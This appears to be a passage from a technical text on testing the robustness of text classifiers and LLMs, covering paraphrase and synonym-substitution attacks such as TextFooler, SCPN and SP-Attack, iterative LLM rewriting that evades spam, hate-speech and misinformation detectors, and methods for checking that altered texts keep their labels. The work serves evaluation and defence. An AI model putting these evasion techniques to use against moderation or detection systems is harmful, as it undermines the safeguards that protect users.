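In the fourth step, the program looks for the set of rules R with the highest total

$$\sum_{x} \max_{r \in R}\ S(x, r(x)) \cdot \text{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

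where r(x) is the text after applying rule r. Each text counts once, through its best rule, so a second rule that flips the same texts adds little. Finding the best set exactly would take too long. The program instead adds whichever rule raises the total most, again and again, and this procedure is mathematically certain to reach at least 63% of the best possible total.

The table lists some of the rules and the share of previously correct answers that each made wrong.

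| Task | Rule | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | "?" → "??" | 3% |
| Questions about a paragraph | "What is" or "What has" → "What's" | 2% |
| Questions about a picture | "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | 3.9% |
| Questions about a picture | "color" → "colour" | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | "is" → "was" | 4% |
| Film reviews | "movie" → "film" | 2% |
| Film reviews | "this" → "that" | 1% |

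A rule can point to the cause of a failure, which a single case rarely does. All the training questions for the picture model began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", so it had never seen a question beginning with "Which". The trouble with "colour" probably came from a training set written by Americans.

Some of the film-review rules don't strictly keep the meaning, despite being called semantically equivalent. Changing "is" to "was" in "It is a really good show to watch" moves the judgement into the past, and a show that was good may not be good now. But the review is still favourable, so a sentiment classifier that switches to "negative" has made a real mistake. The same rule would often change the right answer for a system that answers questions about dates, or one that decides whether one sentence follows from another. A tester therefore has to vet the rules again for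 each task.

Vetting eliminates many rules on some tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing to judge 20 rules per task. On average, they accepted 17.3 of the rules for film reviews but only 8.7 of those for questions about pictures. One rejected rule drops "on" after a verb, which turns "What are the planes parked on?" into "What are the planes parked?"

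Before judging the program's rules, the same 26 people wrote up to ten of their own for each task, with instant feedback on how many answers each rule flipped. Their rules flipped 3.3% of the correct film-review answers, while the program's rules that they accepted flipped 10.9%. For picture questions, the figures were 3.0% and 14.2%. Writing film-review rules took 12.9 minutes, and judging them took 5.4. The comparison favoured the program, which had already tried paraphrases of every validation text, more than a person could do by hand in a quarter of an hour. Still, the results suggest that it makes sense to have the program propose rules and people reject the bad ones.

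Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to repair the film-review classifier. They applied the 16 rules that at least 20 of the 26 people had accepted to the training reviews, and retrained the model on both the original and altered reviews. To test the repair, they applied the same rules to validation reviews that the model had classified correctly. The error rate on these altered reviews fell from 12.6% to 3.4%, while the error rate on unaltered reviews barely changed, from 22.1% to 21.3%. Because they used the same rules for training and testing, the experiment shows that retraining can fix known faults, but not that the model copes better with other rewordings. The classifier was also fastText, a small model that works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so the effects will not be the same size for BERT or an LLM.

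### Changing the structure of a sentence

Iyyer and colleagues wanted candidate paraphrases that back-translation rarely produces, such as ones that reorder clauses or turn a statement into a question. They built a syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), which takes a sentence and a target structure and generates a paraphrase with that structure.

Training such a model takes many paraphrase pairs labelled with their grammatical structures. Iyyer and colleagues used a collection of more than 50 million pairs, which two of them had made earlier by machine-translating the Czech half of a Czech–English collection into English. Each pair consists of an original English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart. The team ran a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, on both sentences. The network then learned to turn the first sentence into the second,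 or the reverse, given the structure of the target sentence. Some pairs differed a lot in structure, and the collection was large enough to contain plenty of examples of each kind of change.

A full grammatical structure is too unwieldy for users to specify, so they supply a template, which is the top two levels of the grammar tree. The template for "She drove home" specifies a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. When the team trained the paraphrasing network on templates alone, the network often produced short, formulaic sentences that lost the original meaning. The team therefore trained a second network to expand a template into a full structure that suits the sentence, and passed that structure to the paraphrasing network.

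Not every sentence fits every template. One poor match turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" Iyyer and colleagues used only the 20 most common templates and kept a paraphrase only if it shared enough words and phrases with the original and scored at least 0.7 for similarity on a model that compares sentence meanings. Some paraphrases that passed still lost content. For example, the paraphrase of one film review omitted its opening words, "moody, heartbreaking".

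One test of a film-review classifier used ten paraphrases, each generated from a different randomly chosen template. For comparison, the test also used the ten most probable back-translations.

| | SCPN | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews broken | 41.8% | 20.2% |
| Adversarial paraphrases that people gave the original label | 77.1% | 68.1% |
| Reviews broken after retraining on such paraphrases | 31.4% | 20.0% |
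| Accuracy on unaltered reviews, before and after retraining | 83.1%, 83.0% | 83.1%, 82.3% |

A review counts as broken if the model fails on even one of up to ten paraphrases, so the 41.8% would probably have risen with more templates. Comparing the columns is more informative, because both methods had about the same number of tries.

For the second row, three crowd workers labelled each of 100 adversarial paraphrases per method. They judged that nearly a quarter of SCPN's apparent successes no longer had the original label, so these were not clear errors by the classifier. On a second task, which used pairs of short, simple sentences, SCPN again broke more examples than back-translation (33.8% against 20.4%), but back-translation's paraphrases were valid slightly more often (81.0% against 77.7%). Rearranging the structure helps less when sentences are short.

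Retraining made the model more robust to SCPN's paraphrases without hurting accuracy on normal reviews. But training and testing used the same templates, as with Ribeiro and colleagues' rules. Iyyer and colleagues note that the result therefore does not show whether retraining helps with other sentence structures.

### Replacing one word after another

TextFooler is the word-substitution program with which Jin and colleagues lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. It first estimates how much each word contributes to the answer by deleting the word and running the classifier again. Let F(x) be the classifier's score for the correct label. The importance of word w is

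$$I(w) = F(x) - F(x \text{ without } w)$$

If the deletion changes the answer, TextFooler also adds the amount by which the new label's score rose. It then works through the following loop:

1. Sort the words by importance and drop very common ones, such as "the" and "when".
2. Take the most important remaining word and list up to 50 substitutes. These are its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), which other researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together.
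3. Keep substitutes that are the same part of speech as the original word.
4. Put each one into the text and discard it if a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, finds the new text too different in meaning.
5. Run the classifier on the texts that are left. If any of them changes the answer, return the one closest in meaning to the original and stop.
6. If none does, keep the substitute that lowers the correct label's score most, and go on to the next word.

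Suppose a classifier gives the sentence about the suffering child a score of 0.90 for "negative". The scores in this table are invented.

| Deleted word | Score for "negative" without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| no | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| suffer | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| child | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| watching | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| pleasure | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The word "no" is by far the most important, but TextFooler doesn't replace it because it is on the list of common words, so it starts with "suffer". Perhaps "endure" lowers the score to 0.62, which is not enough to change the answer, so TextFooler keeps the substitution and moves on to "child". If "kid" lowers the score to 0.45, the answer changes, and the result is "there is no pleasure in watching a kid endure". Most readers would still call the sentence negative, but it is no longer good English.

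Earlier experiments with random word choice showed how much the attack depends on the ranking. The meaning check also affects the results. Without it, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell further, to 6.2%, but the substitutes got worse. In a sentence about animated faces, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the check and with "diction" when it didn't. In the published description, the check compares each new text with the original, but in the pseudocode it compares each one with the latest altered version. If the program follows the pseudocode, small shifts in meaning can add up over several replacements.

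Jin and colleagues list three kinds of bad substitution that get past the filters. Some use the wrong sense of a word, as when "shows the ransom money" becomes "testify the ransom money". Others are ungrammatical, such as replacing "biking" with "motorcycle". The third kind depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" rarely affects whether a review is favourable, but it can change whether one sentence follows from another. In later checks, human raters judged word-substitution attacks much more harshly than the team's own raters did.

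TextFooler's search runs the classifier an average of 166 times for a film review of about 20 words, and 4,403 times for a news article of about 885 words. This costs little with a small model on the tester's own computer, but is expensive with an LLM that charges for every request. TextFooler also needs a score for each label, which some LLM services do not provide.

The texts this search finds are largely specific to the model being tested. When Jin and colleagues gave two older classifiers the altered film reviews that BERT got wrong, the classifiers labelled 84% and 85% of them correctly. Altered sentence pairs misled other models more often. A tester who wants to know which texts a new classifier is likely to get wrong should therefore run the search again rather than reuse another model's failures.

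### How much a single word can do

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) noticed that many successful attacks replace only one word. Single-word changes made up 49% of TextFooler's successes against a BERT film-review classifier and about 66% of the successes of two newer programs. The team therefore studied such changes systematically in *Single Word Change is All You Need*.

They start from the texts that the classifier labels correctly. To test a word w on a text, they put it in place of the first word, then the second, and so on. If the classifier gets any of these versions wrong, w flips the text. The first of their two measures, κ (kappa), is the share of texts that a given word flips. The second, ρ (rho), describes the classifier as a whole. It is the share of all pairs of a text and a vocabulary word in which the word does not flip the text. With V for the vocabulary, the two are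 related by

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

so ρ is 1 minus the average κ. Suppose there are four texts and a vocabulary of three words. The first word flips two texts, the second flips one of the same two, and the third flips none. The κ values are 50%, 25% and 0%, and ρ is 75%. The attack success rate, which only asks whether some word works on each text, is 50%. It would stay at 50% if all three words flipped both vulnerable texts, but ρ would fall to 50%, because the classifier would have more weak spots.

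Xu and colleagues computed ρ exactly for two BERT classifiers by trying every word in every position, which took 115 hours on a graphics processor for film reviews and 197 hours for news topics. The value was 83.8% for film reviews and 90.9% for news, so an average word could flip about 16% of the reviews and 9% of the news texts. The most effective 0.1% of the vocabulary, about 30 words, could flip as many as 49.4% of the reviews and 38.7% of the news texts. For example, inserting "online" into business stories repeatedly made a classifier label them as technology news.

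In MIT's account of the work, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Chandler (2025) writes that this tenth of a percent of the vocabulary is responsible for almost half of all reversals. But the paper measured the share of texts that such words can flip. Ordinary words also flip many texts, so the most powerful words account for only a small part of all reversals.

Neither measure checks whether a substitution preserves the meaning. A word such as "dreadful" is tried in every position, including in place of "great" in "a great film", where the classifier should change its answer. A ρ of 83.8% therefore does not mean that the classifier makes mistakes on the other 16.2% of pairs. The measures are more useful for finding suspicious words, especially ones like "online" that have little to do with the correct label.

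Trying every replacement is too slow for routine use, so Xu and colleagues wrote a faster version. It uses the classifier's gradients, which indicate how its scores would respond to small changes in the input, to predict which replacements are most likely to change the classifier's answer. It tries those first and stops after a set number of failures in a row. Because it misses some replacements that would change the answer, its estimate of ρ is an upper bound. Unlike TextFooler, it needs access to the model's internals.

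To produce adversarial texts, the team's program, SP-Attack, tries the 50 words with the highest κ in each position and selects the version that best combines fluency with similarity to the original. It succeeded on 93.5% of film reviews, compared with 72.4% for TextFooler. Human annotators judged that 93% of SP-Attack's altered reviews kept their label, compared with 69% of TextFooler's. On news, SP-Attack succeeded 82.7% of the time and TextFooler 65.2%, and 87% of SP-Attack's altered texts kept their label, compared with 80% of TextFooler's. Changing less of a text seems to be a fairly good way to keep its label.

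Retraining on single-word changes lowered SP-Attack's success rate on the news classifier from 82.7% to 33.7%. Chandler instead compares 33.7% with 66%, which appears to be the result for a classifier retrained on random word changes. On film reviews the success rate fell less, from 93.5% to 61.8%. By the fast estimate, ρ for film reviews rose more on training reviews, which the classifier had already seen (from 86.4% to 99.8%), than on test reviews (from 77.2% to 83.1%).

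### Candidates written by large language models

An LLM can now do the work of all three older methods. Tran's toolkit has one prompt for changing the vocabulary but keeping the structure, another for changing the structure but keeping the wording, and a third for translating the text into another language and back. Other prompts are for a casual or legal style, plainer language, or more roundabout phrasing. The tester needs no parser or synonym list. In a trial on six texts, the LLM rewrites altered the surface of the text about four times as much as character-level changes did. However, the same prompt can produce a different paraphrase the next time, so testers have to save the texts to make a test repeatable.

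Candidate paraphrases are now easy to produce in bulk. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses a single prompt to ask a model for five paraphrases of a text, telling it to preserve the meaning, avoid negations and keep questions as questions. The model refused only 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, mostly because of explicit language or content that triggered its safety rules. Refusals could be a bigger problem in a test of a hate-speech classifier, because they would remove many of the texts that matter most.

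Paraphrases that an LLM writes without any search lower accuracy surprisingly little. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword multiple-choice questions in three ways. The most harmful lowered accuracy by an average of 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The freely downloadable models they tested lost at most 1.2 points, and some paraphrases raised their scores. The models may be robust to rewording, but Romanou and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o may make the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. If so, its paraphrases are a poor substitute for the ways people phrase things.

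Paraphrases can change a classifier's answer far more often when the rewriting model gets feedback and can try again. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, prompted to recognise spam, hateful or toxic comments, and false political statements. An older method with fixed rewriting instructions changed the answer on at most 1.2% of the texts that the models had classified correctly. When the rewriting model learned after each attempt whether the answer had changed, and could try up to eight times, the rate was between 25% and 100%, depending on the dataset, the model and the version of the method. These are not the newest models, but the difference is large enough to matter for test design, because a low failure rate on one round of paraphrases is weak evidence that a search would also find few failures.

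Some of those successes were probably not classifier errors. Sultana and colleagues used an LLM to check that each rewrite stayed close to the original, but when they read the results, they found that the LLM had approved texts that were missing most of the original content. Rewritten hateful comments were often milder, and spam messages had lost their links and phone numbers. A comment that is no longer hateful should get a different label, so the reported rates are too high as a measure of classifier error.

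Researchers have also combined LLM rewriting with TextFooler's step-by-step approach. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) points out that word replacement can take several thousand runs of the classifier to produce one adversarial text and often damages the meaning. In its method, an LLM rephrases the text, and a program splits the differences into small edits, then tries combinations of them until the classifier's answer changes. The tester can see which edits were enough, which is hard to tell from a complete rewrite.

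Complete rewrites change far more of a text than synonyms do. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) compared several ways of altering research papers before an LLM reviewed them. TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, made edits equal to 7.6% of the text, and the result scored 0.99 on an automatic measure of similarity. Rewriting the text in a different style involved edits equal to more than 130% of it, and the similarity fell to 0.86.

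Large changes to a text make a failure harder to explain. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), the most damaging set of style rewrites pushed LLMs' accuracy at recognising fake news below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The models may judge whether an article is true partly by how it sounds, or the rewrites may be so unlike normal articles that the models would do badly on them at any task. Having the same models sort the same rewritten articles by topic could distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers had not yet run that experiment.

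## Checking that the changed text still deserves its label

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show how a search for errors can go wrong. TextFooler, the synonym-replacing program, changed "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its answer from positive to negative, and TextFooler counted this as a success. But most readers would call the new sentence negative too. If so, BERT is right, and the mistake is in the label that the tester copied from the original.

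A search for failures turns up many texts whose correct label has changed. Suppose that 5% of a program's rewordings are invalid because they change the correct label. A good classifier changes its answer on 80% of these, as it should, and makes a mistake on only 2% of the valid rewordings. Out of 1,000 rewordings, its answer changes on 40 invalid ones and 19 valid ones. About two-thirds of the apparent errors therefore come from invalid rewordings, even though 95% of all the rewordings are valid. This share grows as the classifier improves.

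A tester has to check the texts that changed the model's answer, not just a sample of all the altered texts. When Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 altered benchmark questions, it found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. Those questions were not selected for making a model fail, so the result is weak evidence about texts that a search has picked out.

### Stricter rules and lower success rates

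Morris and colleagues define a successful adversarial text as one that misleads the model and meets a set of constraints. They distinguish four kinds of constraint and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | the meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | the change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
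| Overlap | most of the characters or words stay the same | heavy misspelling of several words |
| Non-suspicion | the text does not look altered | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Which constraints matter depends on the purpose of the test. Somebody who studies how spammers evade a filter may not care about grammar, and a typo test misspells words on purpose. Even a change that meets the semantic constraint can change the correct label. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer.

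The team then checked whether TextFooler and an older program, GeneticAttack, met these constraints. Readers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the team's minimum of 4 ("agree"). Earlier studies had often asked instead how similar two texts were, but people may call two passages similar just because few words differ.

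LanguageTool, a grammar checker, also found new grammatical errors in 38% of the altered texts. Readers who saw real and altered reviews in random order told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Next, Morris and colleagues made TextFooler stricter. The program scores the similarity of two words by comparing their vectors, and synonyms score near 1. It originally accepted any replacement that scored at least 0.5. The team raised this threshold to 0.9 and the threshold for whole sentences to 0.98, because at those values readers agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. They also rejected any text in which LanguageTool found a new error.

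| Texts | Success rate before | Success rate after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

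The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word threshold caused most of this drop. Removing it raised the rate on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised the rate by only one point.

These results also make it hard to compare published success rates. TextFooler's developers reported a higher rate than GeneticAttack's, but that advantage came from accepting worse substitutions. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often.

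The low rates after the change probably understate the true rates of valid errors. Hauser and colleagues object that a threshold at which the average substitution is acceptable also excludes many acceptable substitutions that score lower. The share of short reviews for which TextFooler could find a valid error is probably between 10.6% and 86.6%.

### Judging one substitution at a time

Hauser and colleagues tested four word-substitution programs on BERT classifiers for news topics and Yelp reviews. They showed crowd workers a short fragment before and after a single substitution, with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated each of 100 substitutions per program, using a scale from 1 to 7 for how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. The last column of the table gives the share of substitutions with an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree").

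| Program | Where replacement words come from | Success rate, news | Success rate, Yelp | Acceptable substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | similar word vectors | 85.0% | 90.5% | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet, a database of synonyms | 65.0% | 92.2% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions for the position | 79.4% | 93.5% | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions, with a stricter sentence check | 14.3% | 31.5% | 3% |

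BERT's predictions do worst because a word can fit a sentence without meaning the same as the word it replaces, as with "good" and "bad", which fit most of the same places.

Most successful attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues count one as valid only if every replacement is acceptable. With q for the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) for the share of successful attacks that replace i words, they estimate

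$$\text{share of valid attacks} \approx \sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it replaces one word, 5.8% if it replaces two, and 1.4% if it replaces three. Averaging over the actual numbers of replacements, the team estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's are valid. The team's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve the meaning comes from these estimates.

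The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent, which they are not. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate of valid attacks too high, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with many changes. But the estimate could also be too low if good substitutions cluster in texts whose words have many close synonyms, because more attacks would then contain only good substitutions.

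The team also found that TextFooler follows its pseudocode and checks each new version against the previous one. When they compared every version with the original at the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

### Why automatic filters let wrong words through

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that bad substitutions arise partly because a word can have several senses. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the sense of praising something, but also "urge" and "advocate" under the sense of pushing for it. PWWS draws from the synonyms for all of a word's senses. Of 26,600 words it replaced in news texts, only 20.2% received a synonym for the right sense, while 75.4% received one for a different sense.

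A program chose the sense of each original word, and it will have made some mistakes. WordNet is also a strict standard, since some words it does not list as synonyms would do no harm in a given text. But these faults alone are unlikely to explain such a large mismatch.

Word vectors produce even fewer true synonyms. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms for the right sense, 1.01 for a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word, such as a different tense. WordNet listed no such relation for the other 27.

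The similarity filters that should then remove the bad candidates do so poorly. Chiang and Lee measured how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is guessing. It did well against antonyms (0.98) and random common words (0.90), but scored only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, because these tend to be rated more similar to the original than right-sense synonyms are. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours changes such as "film" to "films".

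Sentence similarity scores are no better at showing whether the label still holds. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even with random common words in up to ten positions, the average score stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, and many programs accept changed texts that score above a threshold of about 0.85 or lower. The sentence models give high scores to any two texts that share most of their words.

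A tester cannot rely on the grammar checker either. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. The stricter version of TextFooler, which uses LanguageTool to check grammar, can therefore accept ungrammatical texts.

### Asking readers for the label

In a classification test, an altered text is valid as long as its original label still applies, even if some of its meaning has changed. The simplest check is therefore to show people the altered text and ask them to label it.

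Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, checked whether altered texts kept their label, using 378 participants, nine word-substitution programs and reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts, mixed together, and never saw two versions of the same text. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts but only 71.9% of the altered ones. They correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which is not significantly worse than for the unaltered texts, but only 55.4% of BAE's, which is little better than chance.

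The unaltered texts are useful because they show how often readers disagree with the dataset's label when nobody has changed anything. Let a be the readers' accuracy on unaltered texts and m the share of altered texts to which they give the original label. If there are two labels, and readers are equally accurate on both kinds of text, the share v of altered texts that are valid satisfies m = va + (1 − v)(1 − a), so that

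$$v = \frac{m + a - 1}{2a - 1}$$

With the numbers above, v is 0.606/0.776, or 78%, so readers' mistakes explain about six points of the shortfall. The formula assumes that an invalid text clearly deserves the opposite label, which is doubtful for texts that have become nonsense.

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested whether people can write valid adversarial texts. They gave 43 crowd workers full-length film reviews and told them to change a RoBERTa classifier's prediction by replacing single words, while keeping the meaning and grammar. The workers saw which words mattered most to the classifier and how each change affected its prediction. They changed the predicted label for 48.8% of the reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews, and only 58% of the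 successful ones had kept their original label. The workers therefore produced a valid error for about 28% of the reviews.

TextFooler changed the classifier's answer on 99.4% of the same reviews, and 93% of those texts kept their label. It may have kept the label so often because it made enough attempts to succeed with smaller changes. The texts that fooled the classifier and kept their label took TextFooler an average of 515 runs of the classifier, compared with 11 for people, and a person with few attempts may choose a word that changes the review's opinion. The percentages of texts that kept their label are all somewhat too high, because the team left out 80 texts that readers rated exactly neutral on average, and these no longer deserve a "positive" or "negative" label.

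The studies seem to contradict each other about TextFooler, but they asked different questions.

| Source | What readers decided | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | whether the changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | whether one substitution preserves the meaning | 24% acceptable, so about 4% of texts valid |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | which label the text deserves | 85.9% kept the label |
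| Mozes and colleagues | how positive or negative the text is | 93% kept the label |

One review from the last experiment shows how both kinds of result can be correct. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the meaning of the phrase. Readers still gave the whole review the most negative rating because the rest of it was clearly negative, so the classifier's switch to "positive" was an error. In a one-sentence review, the same substitution could well have changed the correct label.

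### Letting a language model judge

Paying people to label texts is slow, so testers increasingly use an LLM instead. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, did this to compare their own search program with four others. They asked GPT-4o to classify the altered texts that had made BERT change its answer. Their "consistency rate" is the share of these texts that GPT-4o gives the original label.

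| Texts | GPT-4o's accuracy on the originals | Consistency rate across the five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 60.6% to 66.2% |
| News topics | 89.4% | 73.2% to 87.4% |
| Full-length film reviews | 93.3% | 61.0% to 91.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 92.0% to 94.7% |

More than a third of the apparent errors on short film reviews may not have been errors. The rates are mostly higher for long reviews, which fits the example of the "neatest" film.

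But the consistency rate can be low either because the changes altered the texts' correct labels or because GPT-4o, as the judge, made the same mistakes as BERT. The second cause is plausible because when the programs attacked a version of GPT-4o directly, they changed its answer on 71.7% of the short reviews.

Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered texts from each program. The volunteers gave the original label to between 62.8% and 70.4% of the short film reviews, close to GPT-4o's results. This supports GPT-4o's overall results, but the volunteers judged texts from searches with a larger budget, so the comparison cannot show whether they and GPT-4o would agree about any particular text.

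A judge can also be too lenient. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied fact-checking models, which should reject false claims. One false claim dated a 2007 film to 2010. An LLM rewrote it with the correct year, and the fact-checker stopped rejecting it, which counts as a successful attack under conventional scoring. One rewriting method, which drops details from the claim, had a conventional success rate of 78.4%, but only 0.27% when the rewritten text still had to contain the original falsehood.

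*AtomEval* checks whether a rewritten claim still deserves its label by splitting the original into small statements and testing whether each can be recovered from the rewrite. Two experts labelled 400 rewrites, and their labels imply that 45% were valid. The full procedure accepted 52.5%. A simpler version that judged each rewrite as a whole accepted 69.5%, but only 60% of those were valid. Sultana and colleagues' LLM judge was also too lenient.

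High agreement with people can hide this leniency. Romanou and colleagues report that GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 94% of judgements but accepted 99.8% of the texts in its own larger sample. If it was equally lenient on the texts that people also rated, most of the 6% of disagreements were cases where people rejected the text and GPT-5 accepted it.

When the judge resembles the model under test, the same valid text may mislead both. The text will then look invalid and the tester will discard it, so the collection will lack the errors that the two models share. This is less of a problem when a strong LLM judges texts that misled a small fine-tuned classifier. For a test of the strongest LLMs, there may be no clearly better model to use as a judge.

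Several recent projects try to limit these risks. Tran used a judge stronger than the model that wrote the perturbations, and also measured how much of each text had changed, since a judge's approval is weak evidence when the text is nearly identical to the original. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of perturbed texts and images, has two outside models label each perturbed text without seeing the correct answer. Both must label it correctly, and a person then makes the final decision about every text. Requiring both models to succeed still removes valid texts that are hard for LLMs in general, so the benchmark probably understates how often models fail.

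A tester can also check the judge itself. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this with two kinds of rewritten text. Some rewrites keep the meaning, so the judge's verdict should stay the same. Others reverse the correct label but keep the topic and structure, so the verdict should change. A judge that misses many of these reversals is no use for checking validity, however well it agrees with people on easy cases. An LLM is best used to screen a large collection, with people checking a random sample of both the texts it accepts and the ones it rejects.

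### A procedure for checking validity

The following procedure combines the better features of these studies.

1. Take a random sample of the altered texts that made the model wrong, with enough from each kind of perturbation to judge it separately. If v is the share of valid texts in a sample of n, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√(v(1−v)/n). For a share near 77%, that is 8 points with 100 texts and 4 points with 400. If the texts will become a permanent test set, check all of them.
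2. Mix in unaltered texts, ideally as many as there are altered ones. Take them from other datapoints, so that nobody sees two versions of the same text.
3. Hide the original label, the model's answer and whether the text is altered. Show each text by itself and ask for its label. A question about whether the meaning is the same belongs in a separate task, with the change highlighted.
4. Include "unclear" among the answers. If readers have to choose between "positive" and "negative", they will give half of the meaningless texts the original label by guessing.
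5. Have at least three people label each text independently. Count it as valid if most of them choose the original label, and report how often they disagreed.
6. Add a few items with obvious answers. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The team then added an explanation and rejected workers who failed such items.
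7. Remove the invalid texts from the collection of errors. Keep the unclear ones apart, since they may still be useful for finding out how the model handles unreadable input.

Typo tests need this check too, although testers often skip it. *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, for example, alters only spelling and punctuation and keeps the original labels, which it acknowledges were not verified for each text. Skipping the check is reasonable for light noise, but less so when a typo can change a short word such as "no".

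### Correcting a published failure rate

If a tester has checked every altered text, the correction is simple. Cen and colleagues count a success only if the model is wrong and the text is valid. With vᵢ equal to 1 for a valid text and 0 otherwise, and N for the number of originals that the model classified correctly,

$$\text{valid success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) \neq y_i]\; v_i$$

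Studies usually report only a validity rate from a sample. Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrasing network caused classifier errors on 41.8% of the film-review sentences, and crowd workers gave the original label to 77.1% of the adversarial paraphrases they checked. Multiplying the two rates gives about 32% of sentences with a valid paraphrase that caused an error. For back-translation, the same calculation lowers the figure from 20.2% to about 14%.

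This calculation assumes that each broken sentence had only one adversarial paraphrase, but the network produced up to ten paraphrases per sentence, and one valid failure is enough to break it. If every broken sentence had two adversarial paraphrases, each with an independent 77.1% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one was valid would be 1 − 0.229², or 94.8%, and the corrected rate would be 39.6%. The true rate could also be below 32% if the valid paraphrases were concentrated in a few sentences.

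Even if the assumption holds, a sample of 100 paraphrases has a margin of error of about 8 points, which puts the corrected rate between 29% and 36%. The workers also didn't label any unaltered sentences for comparison, so we can't rule out that they mislabelled some of the paraphrases that appear invalid.

Programs such as TextFooler stop at the first changed text that the classifier gets wrong, even if that text is invalid. Multiplying the success rate by the share of successes that are valid therefore gives the share of texts for which the program returned a valid error. A search that rejected invalid texts and continued might find more valid errors.

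## Scoring the model and each datapoint

After discarding the invalid texts, a tester has the labelled originals and the model's answers before and after each perturbation. Studies summarize such results with different measures, so the same experiment can yield 3%, 7% or 11% depending on the measure.

### Four measures

Let there be N datapoints, with xᵢ for an original text, x′ᵢ for its perturbed version and yᵢ for the label they share. The accuracy drop shows how much worse the model does overall on perturbed text:

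$$\text{accuracy drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x'_i)=y_i]$$

The flip rate shows how often the perturbation changes the answer, whether for better or worse. It does not require labels:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x'_i)\neq f(x_i)]$$

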